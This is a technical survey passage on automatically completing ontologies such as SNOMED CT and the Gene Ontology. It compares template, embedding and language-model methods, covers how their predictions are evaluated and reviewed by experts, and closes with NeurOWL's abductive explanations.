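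The table gives the average F1 score over the seven ontologies. Fine-tuning means training a language model further, here on the axioms of each ontology.

| Method | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), not fine-tuned | 61.5 |
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 72.6 |
| Templates with one blank | 73.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 80.3 |
| Templates and Mistral-7B combined | 88.9 |

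A program that accepted every candidate would average about 69 on these tests, because slightly more than half of the candidates were valid. GPT-4 did only a little better than that, and ChatGPT did worse. The preprint version, *Ontology Completion with Natural Language Inference and Concept Embeddings* (2024), describes the task as highly challenging for large language models, even after fine-tuning. The table covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

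The combined method accepts a candidate axiom if either the templates or the language model accepts it, and uses only templates that occur at least three times. It works because the two find different axioms. The templates recovered "avocado implies grocery produce", which uses a category specific to its ontology and which both Mistral-7B and Llama 3 missed. The language models recovered "fire boat implies emergency vehicle", which requires general knowledge and which the templates missed.

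However, the average overstates the benefit for large ontologies. It gives the same weight to the wine ontology, with 33 test cases, as to the Gene Ontology, with 10,475. The combination scored 100 on wine but 76.2 on the Gene Ontology, where Mistral-7B alone scored 80.3.

### Placing names in a curved space

More recent methods use names and structure in a single model. *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OnT, which builds on an earlier program, HiT. Both use a language model to turn each concept's name into a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits a hierarchy, where each level usually has many more concepts than the one above. General concepts belong near the centre and specific ones farther out.

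HiT learns only from is-a relations between named concepts, whereas OnT covers the rest of EL. It turns a compound concept such as ∃site.KneeJoint into a phrase along the lines of "something that has site some knee joint" and gives it a point too. Training then adjusts the points in several ways:

- For an axiom C ⊑ D, it moves C closer to D than to a randomly chosen concept, and D closer to the centre than C.
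- For a concept joined by "and", it treats the whole as a special case of each part.
- For a role, it learns a rotation combined with a change of scale. Applied to the point for KneeJoint, this should give the point for ∃site.KneeJoint.

Because rotation preserves distances, ∃r.C ⊑ ∃r.D gets the same score as C ⊑ D when the role r involves no change of scale. This matches a valid inference. If every knee joint is a joint, for example, then anything whose site is a knee joint has a joint as its site.

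The score for a candidate C ⊑ D is:

−(distance from C to D + λ × (distance of D from the centre − distance of C from the centre))

The researchers choose the weight λ by testing several values on held-back axioms. Suppose λ is 0.5, Osteoarthritis and Arthritis are 2 apart, and Osteoarthritis is 3 from the centre while Arthritis is 2 from it. M then scores −(2 + 0.5 × (2 − 3)) = −1.5. The reverse axiom, that every arthritis is an osteoarthritis, scores −(2 + 0.5 × (3 − 2)) = −2.5, so the program ranks M higher.

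To test OnT, Yang and colleagues randomly hid a tenth of an ontology's axioms and ranked all the named concepts by how well each completed a hidden axiom. The table shows how highly the correct concepts ranked for the Gene Ontology.

| Method | What it uses | First | In the top 10 | In the top 100 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEM (balls) | Structure | 4% | 35% | 68% | 11,764 |
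| TransBox (boxes) | Structure | 8% | 43% | 67% | 7,092 |
| HiT | Names and is-a relations | 36% | 60% | 73% | 15,080 |
| OnT | Names and all EL axioms | 37% | 67% | 81% | 1,121 |

The hidden answer was among OnT's first ten suggestions in two cases out of three, but the average position was poor because some right answers came extremely far down the list. For GALEN, a medical ontology, OnT's lead over the ball method was smaller. Both had the answer in the top ten in 50% of cases, but OnT ranked it first more often (25% against 14%).

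The axioms hidden in these tests are also ones that editors had thought to write. Mežnar, Bevec and colleagues (2022), in *Ontology Completion with Graph-Based Machine Learning*, warn that real gaps may follow a different pattern. If so, the tests would not predict how well a method finds real gaps.

In a separate test, OnT was trained on the whole Gene Ontology and then had to identify is-a relations that follow from it. It ranked the correct concept in its top ten in only 10% of cases, whereas a reasoner derives every such relation.

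Because OnT works from names, it can score concepts that were not in its training data. Yang and colleagues tested it on two cases from the development of a new anatomy ontology derived from SNOMED CT. In the first, the editors had missed a direct link from "stomach structure" to "digestive organ structure". Three versions of OnT, none trained on SNOMED CT, all scored this link above the existing parents of "stomach structure". In the second, the editors had linked two concepts directly when the link should have passed through an intermediate concept, and all three versions gave this link the lowest score. These cases show that the method can help, but they don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

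OnT can also shortlist concepts for a slower and more capable model to check, as it does for a large language model in *NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding and placing a new concept

Sometimes an ontology lacks the concept itself, as the clinic's ontology lacked bone spurs. A program must then find a new term, usually in text, and work out where it belongs in the ontology. *A Language Model based Framework for New Concept Placement in Ontologies* (2024) defines placement as choosing an existing link from a child C to a parent P and inserting the new concept m between them, so that C ⊑ m ⊑ P.

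In an example from the March 2017 version of SNOMED CT, the new concept is "psoriatic arthritis", which a scientific article mentions. It belongs below "psoriasis with arthropathy" and above a form of psoriatic arthritis that affects the end joints of the fingers. Other new concepts have no children. "Neurocognitive impairment", for example, goes below "cognitive disorder" and also needs a role statement recording that a disease causes it.

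The earlier variant of the knee ontology has no concept Osteoarthritis and links KneeOsteoarthritis directly to Arthritis. If a program finds the word "osteoarthritis" in an article and inserts it as a concept between these two, it adds two axioms, K1 and M, and makes the direct link redundant. If it identifies Arthritis as the parent but misses KneeOsteoarthritis as the child, it adds only M, and the new concept does not cover osteoarthritis of the knee.

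Researchers can test placement by comparing an old version of an ontology with a newer one. *Ontology Enrichment from Texts* (2023) does this with the SNOMED CT versions of September 2014 and March 2017. Concepts that appear only in the later version serve as the missing concepts, and their parents and children in that version are the correct answers. These are gaps that editors actually filled, unlike those made by randomly deleting axioms. The test still leaves out anything the editors had not noticed by 2017.

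A language model can also place a concept by answering a series of questions. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023) builds a hierarchy by asking a model for the subconcepts of a concept, then asking which existing concepts are more general or more specific than each new one. The model may classify A as a kind of B and B as a kind of C, but not A as a kind of C. It may also place a concept both above and below another. These inconsistencies may arise because an earlier answer was wrong, such as that healthcare facilities are commercial buildings, or because everyday words are vague and people would not apply them consistently either.

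A user may need only the closest existing concepts, not a new one. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) studies how to find them in SNOMED CT when the search term is not in the ontology.

### Building a hierarchy from text

Programs have extracted is-a relations from text since the 1990s, at first by looking for phrases like "joint diseases such as gout". *OntoLearner* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. Microsoft's Probase later collected 2.7 million concepts from 1.68 billion web pages, but like other large collections of its time, it was only loosely structured and lacked logical rigour. Researchers first tested large language models on this task in a 2023 study, LLMs4OL, and have run a series of challenges under that name since 2024.

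The 2025 challenge had 11 teams with accepted papers. One task gave teams a list of concepts and asked for all the is-a links among them. The table shows the best score for each ontology, from Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview*. The number of possible links is the number of ordered pairs of different concepts in the test.

| Ontology | Concepts | Links to find | Possible links | Best F1 |
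|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatOnto (materials) | 370 | 361 | 137,000 | 0.66 |
| Schema.org (general) | 359 | 311 | 129,000 | 0.66 |
| SWEET (environment) | 4,118 | 4,774 | 17 million | 0.50 |
| PO (plants) | 916 | 860 | 838,000 | 0.48 |
| OBI (biomedical studies) | 2,821 | 3,536 | 8 million | 0.40 |
| PROCO (chemistry) | 530 | 563 | 280,000 | 0.39 |
| DOID (human diseases) | 7,411 | 12,396 | 55 million | 0.18 |
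| FoodOn (food) | 20,148 | 22,723 | 406 million | 0.12 |

The scores for the two largest ontologies are far below those in the study by Li and colleagues, mainly because that study tested models on judging given candidates, which is much easier than finding the few true links among millions of pairs. If a program accepted 90% of true links and 1% of false ones, 99% of the links it accepted would be true on a test with equal numbers of each. On FoodOn, it would accept about 20,000 true links and 4 million false ones, so 99.5% of the links it accepted would be false.

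Teams therefore tried to discard most pairs before running a model on the rest. IRIS kept only pairs whose concept names had similar embeddings, which sharply improved its scores. Ontology size does not fully explain the scores, though. The best score on the small PROCO ontology was lower than the best on SWEET, which has nearly eight times as many concepts. Only two teams appear in the results for each of the two largest ontologies, so few methods were tried on them.

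The scoring rule also counts a proposed link as correct only if the ontology lists exactly that link, so a true link that the editors had overlooked would have counted as an error.

Two other tasks gave even more uneven results. In term typing, a program assigns a term to a general class, such as "aspirin" to "pharmaceutical drug". The best F1 was 0.94 on OBI but 0.17 on an engineering ontology for which the teams had no training data. The other task was finding relations besides is-a, such as "aspirin treats headache". The best score was 0.63 on SWEET and 0.008 on FoodOn, and no team attempted the Gene Ontology. Most teams used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may do better.

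*When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning let small models outperform much larger ones in the first LLMs4OL study. In *OntoLearner*, Babaei Giglou and colleagues tested 22 retrieval models and 12 large language models on a collection of 180 ontologies. They conclude that failures increase with the complexity of the ontology rather than with the size or design of the model.

The third LLMs4OL challenge took place in Bari in October 2026. The organisers had observed that leaderboards encouraged teams to chase small improvements in score, and they simplified how teams submitted their work (LLMs4OL, 2026). *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) describes one system from the challenge, which retrieves related material for the language model and filters the output against an allowed vocabulary.

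Lisena, Plu and colleagues (2026), in *LettRAGraph at LLMs4OL 2026 task flagship*, ran a language model with two different prompts and kept only the statements that appeared both times. Such a filter can remove accidental errors, but it also loses true statements that only one prompt produced and keeps errors that both produced.

### Which predictions come with grounds

An expert who reviews a predicted axiom needs to know more than its score. The methods differ in what they could offer in support of M:

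| Method | Possible grounds for M |
|---|---|
| Balls or boxes | The region for osteoarthritis lies inside the region for arthritis. |
| Classifier for pairs of phrases | None besides the score |
| OnT | The positions of the two points |
| Templates | The ontology already places similar diseases, such as gout, under arthritis. |
| Large language model | A reason in words |

The regions and points only restate the prediction in numbers. The templates give an expert existing axioms of the same form to check. This argument by analogy can mislead, since similar diseases may belong under different concepts, but the expert can see which analogy the program used.

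A language model can give reasons in ordinary words. In the 2025 challenge, the DREAM-LLMs team asked several models to choose a class for each term and briefly justify the choice. One model then reviewed all the answers and justifications and made the final decision. This worked better than standard prompting, so the reasons were useful, but that does not prove that each model chose its answer for the reason it gave.

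Mežnar and colleagues obtained reasons for predicted links from a method that uses only structure. They turned eight ontologies and similar resources into networks, with concepts as nodes and any relation between two concepts as a link, and compared 13 methods for predicting missing links. One of these, SNoRe, describes each concept by symbolic features that a person can interpret, because each feature measures how closely the concept's surroundings in the network resemble those of a particular named concept.

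For the Gene Ontology, the most important feature was "apoptotic process", a form of programmed cell death. Two concepts were more likely to have a link if their surroundings both resembled those of this process. The researchers suggest that editors start looking for gaps near that concept. Feature importance explains the model's behaviour in general, and a further technique would be needed to show which features supported a particular link.

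SNoRe also had the best average rank for accuracy among the 13 methods. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a real link scores higher than a random unlinked pair. Guessing gives 50%. SNoRe reached 80% on the Gene Ontology, which has about 2.3 links per concept, but only 65% on FoodOn and 59% on a small ontology of SNOMED CT's upper levels, which both have 1.2. A network with so few links is nearly a tree, and most of its concepts have too few neighbours to reveal a pattern.

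The grounds are also limited because most of the methods, including SNoRe, used a version of the network whose links have no direction or label. If SNoRe proposed a link between osteoarthritis and arthritis, an expert would still have to decide whether it is an is-a relation and, if so, which condition is a kind of the other.

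## Whether a predicted axiom can be trusted

An editor who receives a list of predicted axioms needs to know how often such predictions are right. Developers usually estimate this by hiding some recorded statements and checking how highly their model ranks each one among the alternatives. But the alternatives include true statements that nobody has recorded, and the test counts them as false. A model that ranks one of these above the hidden statement therefore gets a lower score for correctly identifying a gap in the ontology.

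### Discoveries that count as errors

Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, show this with a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation. They had a model predict which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The hidden answers were swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth. It ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above them, all of which were part of the Games but missing from the recorded answers. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank, and here it was 0.20. When they added the missing sports to the correct answers, it rose to 0.82.

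Developers remove known answers from the ranking, a step called filtering, but this misses correct answers that were never recorded. In an example from *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026), a model predicting places in Quebec ranked the town of Rosemère 146th. Filtering removed 137 recorded places and moved it up to ninth. Seven of the eight places still above it are also in Quebec, so it should have ranked second.

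Unrecorded answers also make good and bad models score similarly. Suppose a question has 20 true answers, of which the graph records ten. A perfect model ranks all 20 at the top, in no particular order. After filtering, each recorded answer competes with the ten unrecorded ones and is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 11th, which gives an average score of 0.27. A model that recognises only half of the recorded answers and half of the unrecorded ones, and ranks the rest far down, scores about 0.20. Yang, Lin and Zhang prove that when many answers are missing, the expected score rises only with the logarithm of a model's true strength. Chance can then easily put the weaker model ahead.

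Tests on ontologies can also be flawed because some of the supposedly false axioms are entailed. *DELE* gives a toy ontology with two axioms, A ⊓ B ⊑ E and F ⊑ B. To make a false example, a program replaces E in the first axiom with A, B, E or F at random. Choosing A or B gives an axiom that is true by logic alone, and choosing E gives back the original axiom. Three of the four possible "false" examples are therefore true in every model of the ontology. A reasoner can find and remove these, but it cannot remove true axioms that are undetermined, such as M.

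### Four criteria for a model's scores

Mashkova and Hoehndorf compare a model's scores with what the ontology entails and rules out, instead of with what editors happened to record. They define four criteria, from weakest to strictest:

- **Discrimination**: every entailed axiom scores higher than every contradicted one.
- **Logical admissibility**: every entailed or undetermined axiom scores higher than every contradicted one.
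- **Monotonic logical faithfulness**: every contradicted axiom scores lower than every undetermined one, and every undetermined axiom scores lower than every entailed one.
- **Probabilistic logical faithfulness**: if one axiom holds in a larger share of the ontology's models than another, it scores higher.

The example ontology consists of K1 to K4 and the two earlier additions about knee joints that make it contradict KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis. M is still undetermined, and the ontology entails KneeArthritis ⊑ JointDisease. The table gives the scores of three invented programs.

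| Program | KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis | M | KneeArthritis ⊑ JointDisease | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Discrimination |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Discrimination and admissibility |
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Discrimination, admissibility and monotonic faithfulness |

If an editor reviewed every axiom to which P gave a score at least as high as M's, they would have to read an impossible axiom. With Q or R, the editor could set a threshold that keeps M and excludes the impossible axiom. Whether R is also probabilistically faithful depends on how it orders the other undetermined axioms.

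Each criterion implies the weaker ones, provided that there is at least one axiom of each standing:

1. A contradicted axiom holds in none of the models, an entailed axiom in all of them, and an undetermined axiom in some. A program that follows these shares therefore puts the three groups in the right order, so probabilistic faithfulness implies monotonic faithfulness.
2. If contradicted axioms score below undetermined ones, and these score below entailed ones, then contradicted axioms score below both groups, which is admissibility.
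3. Admissibility covers entailed axioms, so it implies discrimination.

P and Q show that neither of the two weaker criteria implies the next stricter one. Monotonic faithfulness also does not imply probabilistic faithfulness, because it does not rank undetermined axioms against each other.

### Counting the models

An ontology normally has infinitely many models, so the share in which an axiom holds has no obvious meaning. Mashkova and Hoehndorf therefore count only the models over a fixed, finite set of things. The relative model count of an axiom is:

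number of models of the ontology with the axiom added / number of models of the ontology

In their worked example, the ontology contains only the axiom A ⊑ B. The example also has a third concept name C, a role r, and two individuals, a₁ and a₂. An interpretation specifies whether each individual belongs to A, B and C, and whether r holds for each of the four ordered pairs, which makes ten yes-or-no choices.

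The axiom rules out any individual that is in A but not in B. This leaves three of the four combinations of membership in A and B for each individual, and nine for the two together. The other six choices are free, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. The ontology therefore has 9 × 64 = 576 models.

Now add ∃r.A ⊑ C, which means that anything r links to a member of A must be in C. The number of models depends on which individuals are in A:

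| Members of A | Choices for B | Choices for r and C | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| Only a₁ | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| Only a₂ | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| Both | 1 | 25 | 25 |

If only a₁ is in A, an individual that r links to a₁ must be in C, and one without that link may be in C or not, which gives three possibilities. The link to a₂ may be present or absent, so each individual has six possibilities and two individuals have 6 × 6 = 36. If a₁ and a₂ are both in A, an individual with no links may be in C or not, and one that r links to a₁, a₂ or both must be in C. That gives five possibilities for one individual and 5 × 5 = 25 for two.

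The total is 425, so the relative model count is 425/576, or about 0.74.

This number measures how much an axiom restricts the models, not how likely it is to be true. Over two things, the original K1 to K4 have 3,465 models. M holds in 1,265 of them (0.365), and the absurd axiom KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis holds in 1,297 (0.374). A program that met the strictest criterion would therefore have to score the absurd axiom above M. Mashkova and Hoehndorf call the count a plausibility target, but it reflects only what the axioms allow, and a program that uses medical knowledge should depart from it. The other three criteria don't have this problem, because they only require a program to be consistent with what a reasoner can prove.

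Exact counting is also infeasible for large ontologies, so Mashkova and Hoehndorf intend probabilistic faithfulness for benchmarks. The other criteria need only a reasoner.

### How seven models scored

The researchers tested seven embedding models on a pizza ontology with 106 concepts and a slice of the Gene Ontology with 653. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are methods for knowledge graphs, and BoxE is a hybrid that uses boxes. ELEmbeddings and EmEL++ use balls, and Box²EL uses boxes. A reasoner supplied entailed, contradicted and undetermined axioms.

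The table shows the results for is-a relations in the pizza ontology. Guessing would give about 50% in the third and fourth columns.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Pairs in which the entailed axiom beat the contradicted one | Pairs in which the contradicted axiom tied with or beat the undetermined one | Correlation with relative model count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.20 | 61% | 61% | 0.18 |
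| Box²EL | 0.17 | 74% | 60% | 0.53 |
| EmEL++ | 0.15 | 73% | 49% | 0.63 |
| ELEmbeddings | 0.14 | 70% | 48% | 0.62 |
| BoxE | 0.10 | 42% | 73% | 0.16 |
| ComplEx | 0.08 | 53% | 45% | −0.13 |
| DistMult | 0.05 | 52% | 47% | −0.03 |

TransE had the best ranking accuracy but did worse than guessing at separating possible axioms from impossible ones. On the Gene Ontology slice, it again had the best ranking accuracy (0.24), but its separation was close to chance. Box²EL separated the two groups best there, with errors in 25% of pairs, although its ranking accuracy was 0.09. A developer who chose a model by ranking accuracy, the usual measure, would have picked the wrong one for separating possible axioms from impossible ones.

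No model met all four criteria. Mashkova and Hoehndorf conclude that current models satisfy discrimination but not monotonic faithfulness. The claim about discrimination is generous, because their definition allows no exceptions and the best model put the entailed is-a relation first in only 74% of pairs.

The results also varied with the form of the axiom. For disjointness axioms in the pizza ontology, the three ontology models made errors in only 6% of pairs on average when separating undetermined axioms from contradicted ones. For axioms of the form C ⊓ D ⊑ E, the two ball methods almost always ranked contradicted axioms above entailed ones. Their released code does not use the size of the ball for E, so an axiom can score well even if that ball is far too small to contain the overlap of C and D.

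The top of the ranking looked better, with contradicted axioms making up 1% to 6% of the top ten suggestions for pizza is-a relations. An editor who reads only the top few would rarely see an impossible axiom, even though the order further down is unreliable.

### Training on impossible axioms

Normal training picks false examples at random, so they include both impossible axioms and axioms that are merely unrecorded. Mashkova and Hoehndorf instead took the false examples from axioms that the ontology contradicts. They tested this with the three ontology models and four forms of axiom, 12 settings in all, and measured how often a model ranked a contradicted, an undetermined and an entailed axiom in the wrong order. Random scores would give the wrong order five times out of six.

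In all 12 settings, the failure rate was lower with only contradicted examples than with only random ones. The largest drop was from 61% to 48%, for Box²EL on axioms of the form ∃r.C ⊑ D, and the smallest was within the noise. Ranking accuracy fell in six settings, but not in the one where Box²EL improved most. Failure rates still exceeded 43% in most settings.

The experiment is limited because both ontologies are small and the reasoner supplied no contradicted axioms for three of the five forms in the Gene Ontology slice. The counts also covered only models with two things, which is too few for some ontologies. Suppose every margherita has a cheese topping and a tomato topping, and pizzas, cheese toppings and tomato toppings are all disjoint. A margherita then requires three things, so no model with two things contains one. "Every margherita is spicy" therefore holds in all of those models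 and gets a count of 1, as if the ontology entailed it. Mashkova and Hoehndorf state that two things suffice for the axioms they tested, but others who use the method would have to check this for their own ontology.

### Artificial gaps and remembered answers

A sound scoring rule does not help if the statements hidden for a test differ from those that are really missing. *OMNIA* (2026), a system for completing knowledge graphs, simulates gaps by deleting 20% of the facts at random, which the paper calls a controlled proxy for real incompleteness. Random deletion mostly removes facts about well-documented things, because they have the most facts. Moon and colleagues found that two leading models were much more accurate on facts about popular things and relations than on facts about rare ones. If real gaps are mostly in little-studied areas, such as rare diseases, random-deletion tests overstate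 how well a model will fill them.

Another concern is that language models may have memorized public ontologies, since many were trained on web pages that include them. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match concept identifiers with names, such as GO:0001822 with "kidney development". The numbers are arbitrary, so a correct match is evidence of memorization. The models correctly matched some identifiers from the Gene Ontology, an anatomy ontology, a disease classification and Wikidata, and they did better on concepts that appear more often on the web.

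A model may remember an axiom hidden for testing instead of inferring it. A link that the model recalls from a textbook can still be correct and missing from the ontology, but a high test score would then be weak evidence that the model can fill gaps that no published source covers.

*Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* (2024) replaced English terms with gibberish while keeping the relations between the concepts. The models did not reason consistently about these relations and relied on word meanings they had already learned.

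One precaution is to test on recently added concepts, as was done with the two versions of SNOMED CT. Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, using the newest terms from ten ontologies, usually 50 from each.

### What a reasoner can refute

Some systems check a model's output with a reasoner before an expert sees it. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) does this for definitions that a language model drafts for newly added biomedical concepts. It reports separately how often a draft uses something missing from the ontology and how often the reasoner finds a conflict.

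Passing such a check means little if the ontology can contradict very few statements. The pizza ontology used by Mashkova and Hoehndorf had 398 disjointness axioms, and the reasoner found 914 is-a relations that contradicted it for use in the test. The Gene Ontology slice was six times larger but had only 29 disjointness axioms, and the reasoner found only 38 such relations. The medical ontology GALEN has no disjointness axioms, so it was unsuitable for the experiment.

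Adding disjointness axioms may not be enough. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) used ontologies to check the work of language-model agents that answer questions from knowledge graphs. Disjointness axioms flagged no answer that other kinds of axiom missed. This was true of the seven disjoint pairs in a human-built ontology and of the 73 to 759 pairs that a language model added to other ontologies. The checks that did add flags either limited the kinds of things a relation can link or required the ontology to declare every term, but they also caused most of the false alarms. None of the ontologies that were human-built or automatically derived from data caught the artificial faults that changed the meaning of a query.

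### What experts found

Since a reasoner can reject so little, most of the evidence about predicted axioms comes from people who read them. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) reports that two knowledge engineers from the project reviewed 429 links that GPT-4o proposed between concepts and accepted 344 (80%). They accepted 85% of links within a single field and 75% of links between fields. Only one of them judged the 155 links about microscopy. In *Scientific knowledge graph and ontology generation using open large language models*, two experts judged 64.5% of sampled is-a relations correct and found no clear pattern in the errors.

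If 80% of such links are correct, an editor who added 1,000 of them without reading them would introduce about 200 false axioms, and a reasoner would derive further false conclusions from those axioms.

Toro and colleagues found that their system proposed relations with high precision, though slightly less than a reasoner working from logical definitions. Ontology editors rated the definitions it wrote as acceptable but worse than those written by people. Evaluators who were most confident in their knowledge of a field noticed more flaws, so a less expert reviewer might approve text that a specialist would reject. Newer language models may do better than those in these studies.

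An editor with limited time most needs to know how many of the top suggestions are true. *BLADE* (2026) measures this by hiding true facts before training, mixing them with false ones that use the same relations, and calculating the precision of the model's top choices for a fixed number of reviews. It separately reports whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 are true. Both results depend on the share of false candidates in the mixture, as with the links in FoodOn.

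Expert judgements are also imperfect. When two annotators checked the altered axioms in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, their agreement was 0.80 for the wine ontology but 0.58 for the Gene Ontology, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were trained in formal knowledge representation, which alone does not equip someone to judge statements about genes.

In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model and human annotators labelled concepts as required or not required and disagreed in 16 cases. The annotators reviewed these cases together with the model's reasoning, and the paper concludes that the model had found real oversights in their work. It recommends accepting high-confidence predictions automatically and sending only ambiguous ones to experts. But seeing the model's reasoning during the review may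 have swayed the annotators, and nobody re-examined the cases where they and the model agreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed.

According to the review *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, the Gene Ontology's editors already use AI agents for a growing number of routine but laborious tasks.

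## Explanations that contain a predicted axiom

An expert who reviews predicted axioms knows they are proposals, but a doctor who asks a program a question may find one in an explanation, beside axioms that editors wrote and checked. Mahmood and colleagues call this kind of explanation an "abductive justification". The program adds a hypothesis to the ontology, then computes a justification for the conclusion in the usual way. A reasoner can check it like any other justification, but at least one of its axioms is a guess, because the conclusion did not follow before the program added the hypothesis.

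### How NeurOWL searches for the missing step

Yang and colleagues built NeurOWL to answer questions of the form "Is every A a B?" over an ontology with gaps. It combines a reasoner, an embedding that ranks candidate axioms and a language model that accepts or rejects them. Classical abduction assumes that the missing conclusion is true, whereas NeurOWL can also answer no. It works through these steps and goes on to the next only if the current one finds nothing:

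1. A reasoner checks whether the ontology entails A ⊑ B. If it does, the program answers yes and returns an ordinary justification.
2. The program looks at the children of B, the concepts directly below it. For each child C, the ontology already entails C ⊑ B, so A ⊑ C would complete the link. If the language model accepts A ⊑ C, the explanation is that axiom plus a justification for C ⊑ B.
3. The program looks at the parents of A. Here the ontology already entails A ⊑ C, and the language model judges C ⊑ B.
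4. The program searches the whole ontology for a bridge concept C. It ranks the candidates by the average of the embedding's scores for A ⊑ C and C ⊑ B. If the model accepts both axioms, they form the explanation, which then contains nothing that an editor wrote.
5. The program asks the model directly whether every A is a B. After a yes, A ⊑ B is its own explanation. After a no, the program answers no and gives no explanation.

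The language model in the main tests, Qwen3.5-9B, normally received only the ten best-ranked candidates and output just yes or no for each.

### Two explanations for one answer

Suppose a doctor asks whether knee osteoarthritis is a joint disease. K1 to K4 do not entail KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ JointDisease, but two of the searches can supply it.

| Search | Axiom in the ontology | Predicted axiom | Explanation |
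|---|---|---|---|
| Children of JointDisease | K4: Arthritis ⊑ JointDisease | N: KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis | {N, K4} |
| Parents of KneeOsteoarthritis | K1: KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Osteoarthritis | J: Osteoarthritis ⊑ JointDisease | {K1, J} |

The program tries the children first, so it returns {N, K4} if the model accepts N, and {K1, J} if the model rejects N but accepts J. Both explanations are valid and give the same correct answer. But N is true only if osteoarthritis of the knee is an arthritis, and SNOMED CT's editors did not model it as one until 2024. J is true on either view, because osteoarthritis damages joints whether or not it inflames them. Someone who rejects N should reject the explanation {N, K4} but still accept its conclusion.

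Adding N to the ontology would also place knee osteoarthritis under knee arthritis, which would change the results of every search for knee arthritis. Adding J would not. A reviewer who approves N because the conclusion about joint disease is obviously right would also add a disputed claim to the ontology.

Neither search produces M. Yang and colleagues suggest feeding a predicted axiom back into the program as a new question to find finer steps. In their example, the program first links a carcinoma on the front wall of the nasopharynx (the upper part of the throat) to "disorder of nasopharynx". Over four rounds, it finds increasingly specific concepts between the two, ending with "primary malignant neoplasm of anterior wall of nasopharynx". All the axioms it predicts in this example are correct.

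The same method does badly on the knee example. If the new question is N, the only child of Arthritis is KneeArthritis, so the program proposes S, that knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis. A model that accepted N would probably accept S too, which would again give the backwards explanation that knee osteoarthritis is an arthritis because it is a knee arthritis. Another round, on S itself, finds no true bridge among the six concept names and ends with the direct check. The program would propose M only if the model rejected S in the second round.

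### Right answers with wrong reasons

To test NeurOWL, Yang and colleagues removed a random 5% of the axioms from each of three ontologies (FoodOn, the Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT) and kept the intact versions as answer keys. For each ontology, they chose 1,000 relations that follow from the intact version but not from the reduced one, so the right answer is yes. They also made two sets of 1,000 relations whose right answer is no. In the random set, they replaced B with an arbitrary concept, and in the hard set, they replaced it with a concept close to B, usually within four links in the hierarchy.

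A harder version of the test concerned "has some" statements. The researchers removed 30% of these from SNOMED CT and 10% from the Gene Ontology, along with the is-a parents of the concepts mentioned in those statements. The program then had to judge relations such as A ⊑ ∃r.B, which means that every A has relation r to some B.

The answer score is the F1 score for the yes-or-no answers. The strict explanation score is also an F1 score, but it counts a yes as correct only if the intact ontology confirms every bridge concept the program returned.

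| Test | Answer, random set | Strict explanation, random set | Answer, hard set | Strict explanation, hard set | Correct yes answers with only right bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn | 0.960 | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.683 | 71% |
| SNOMED CT | 0.968 | 0.662 | 0.862 | 0.571 | 53% |
| Gene Ontology | 0.834 | 0.539 | 0.766 | 0.486 | 52% |
| SNOMED CT, "has some" | 0.867 | 0.184 | 0.778 | 0.156 | 13% |
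| Gene Ontology, "has some" | 0.756 | 0.156 | 0.672 | 0.131 | 14% |

The last column follows from the published F1 scores. If the answer is yes for t of the 1,000 true relations and for f false ones, F1 is 2t / (t + f + 1,000), so t = (1,000 + f) × F1 / (2 − F1). Because f is the same for both scores, the factor (1,000 + f) cancels in the ratio of the two t values. For SNOMED CT, that ratio is (0.662 / 1.338) ÷ (0.968 / 1.032) = 0.53.

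On SNOMED CT, 84 of the 1,000 true relations reached the direct check, where the model rejected 69% of them. NeurOWL therefore answered yes to about 942 of the 1,000. About 740 of these answers included at least one correct bridge concept, but only about 500 included no wrong ones. For "has some" statements, only about one in eight correct yes answers had entirely correct reasons.

By the same calculation, NeurOWL wrongly accepted about four of the 1,000 random false relations for SNOMED CT but about 240 of the hard ones. Some of the hard ones may be true, since they count as false only because the ontology doesn't entail them. Yang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit them, and it judged 31 valid and 50 uncertain. Even if all 81 were true and NeurOWL had accepted them all, about 160 errors would remain.

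In one error, the similarity search returned a fish from the mackerel family as the bridge for a different fish from the same family. The two have similar names and are close together in the hierarchy, and the language model classified one as a kind of the other. The resulting chain is logically valid, but its predicted step is false and so is its conclusion.

For "has some" statements, when a relation needed the similarity search, the 100 candidates given to the model included the right statement in only 58% of cases for SNOMED CT and 21% for the Gene Ontology. Without the right statement, the program could still reach the right answer by using a wrong one.

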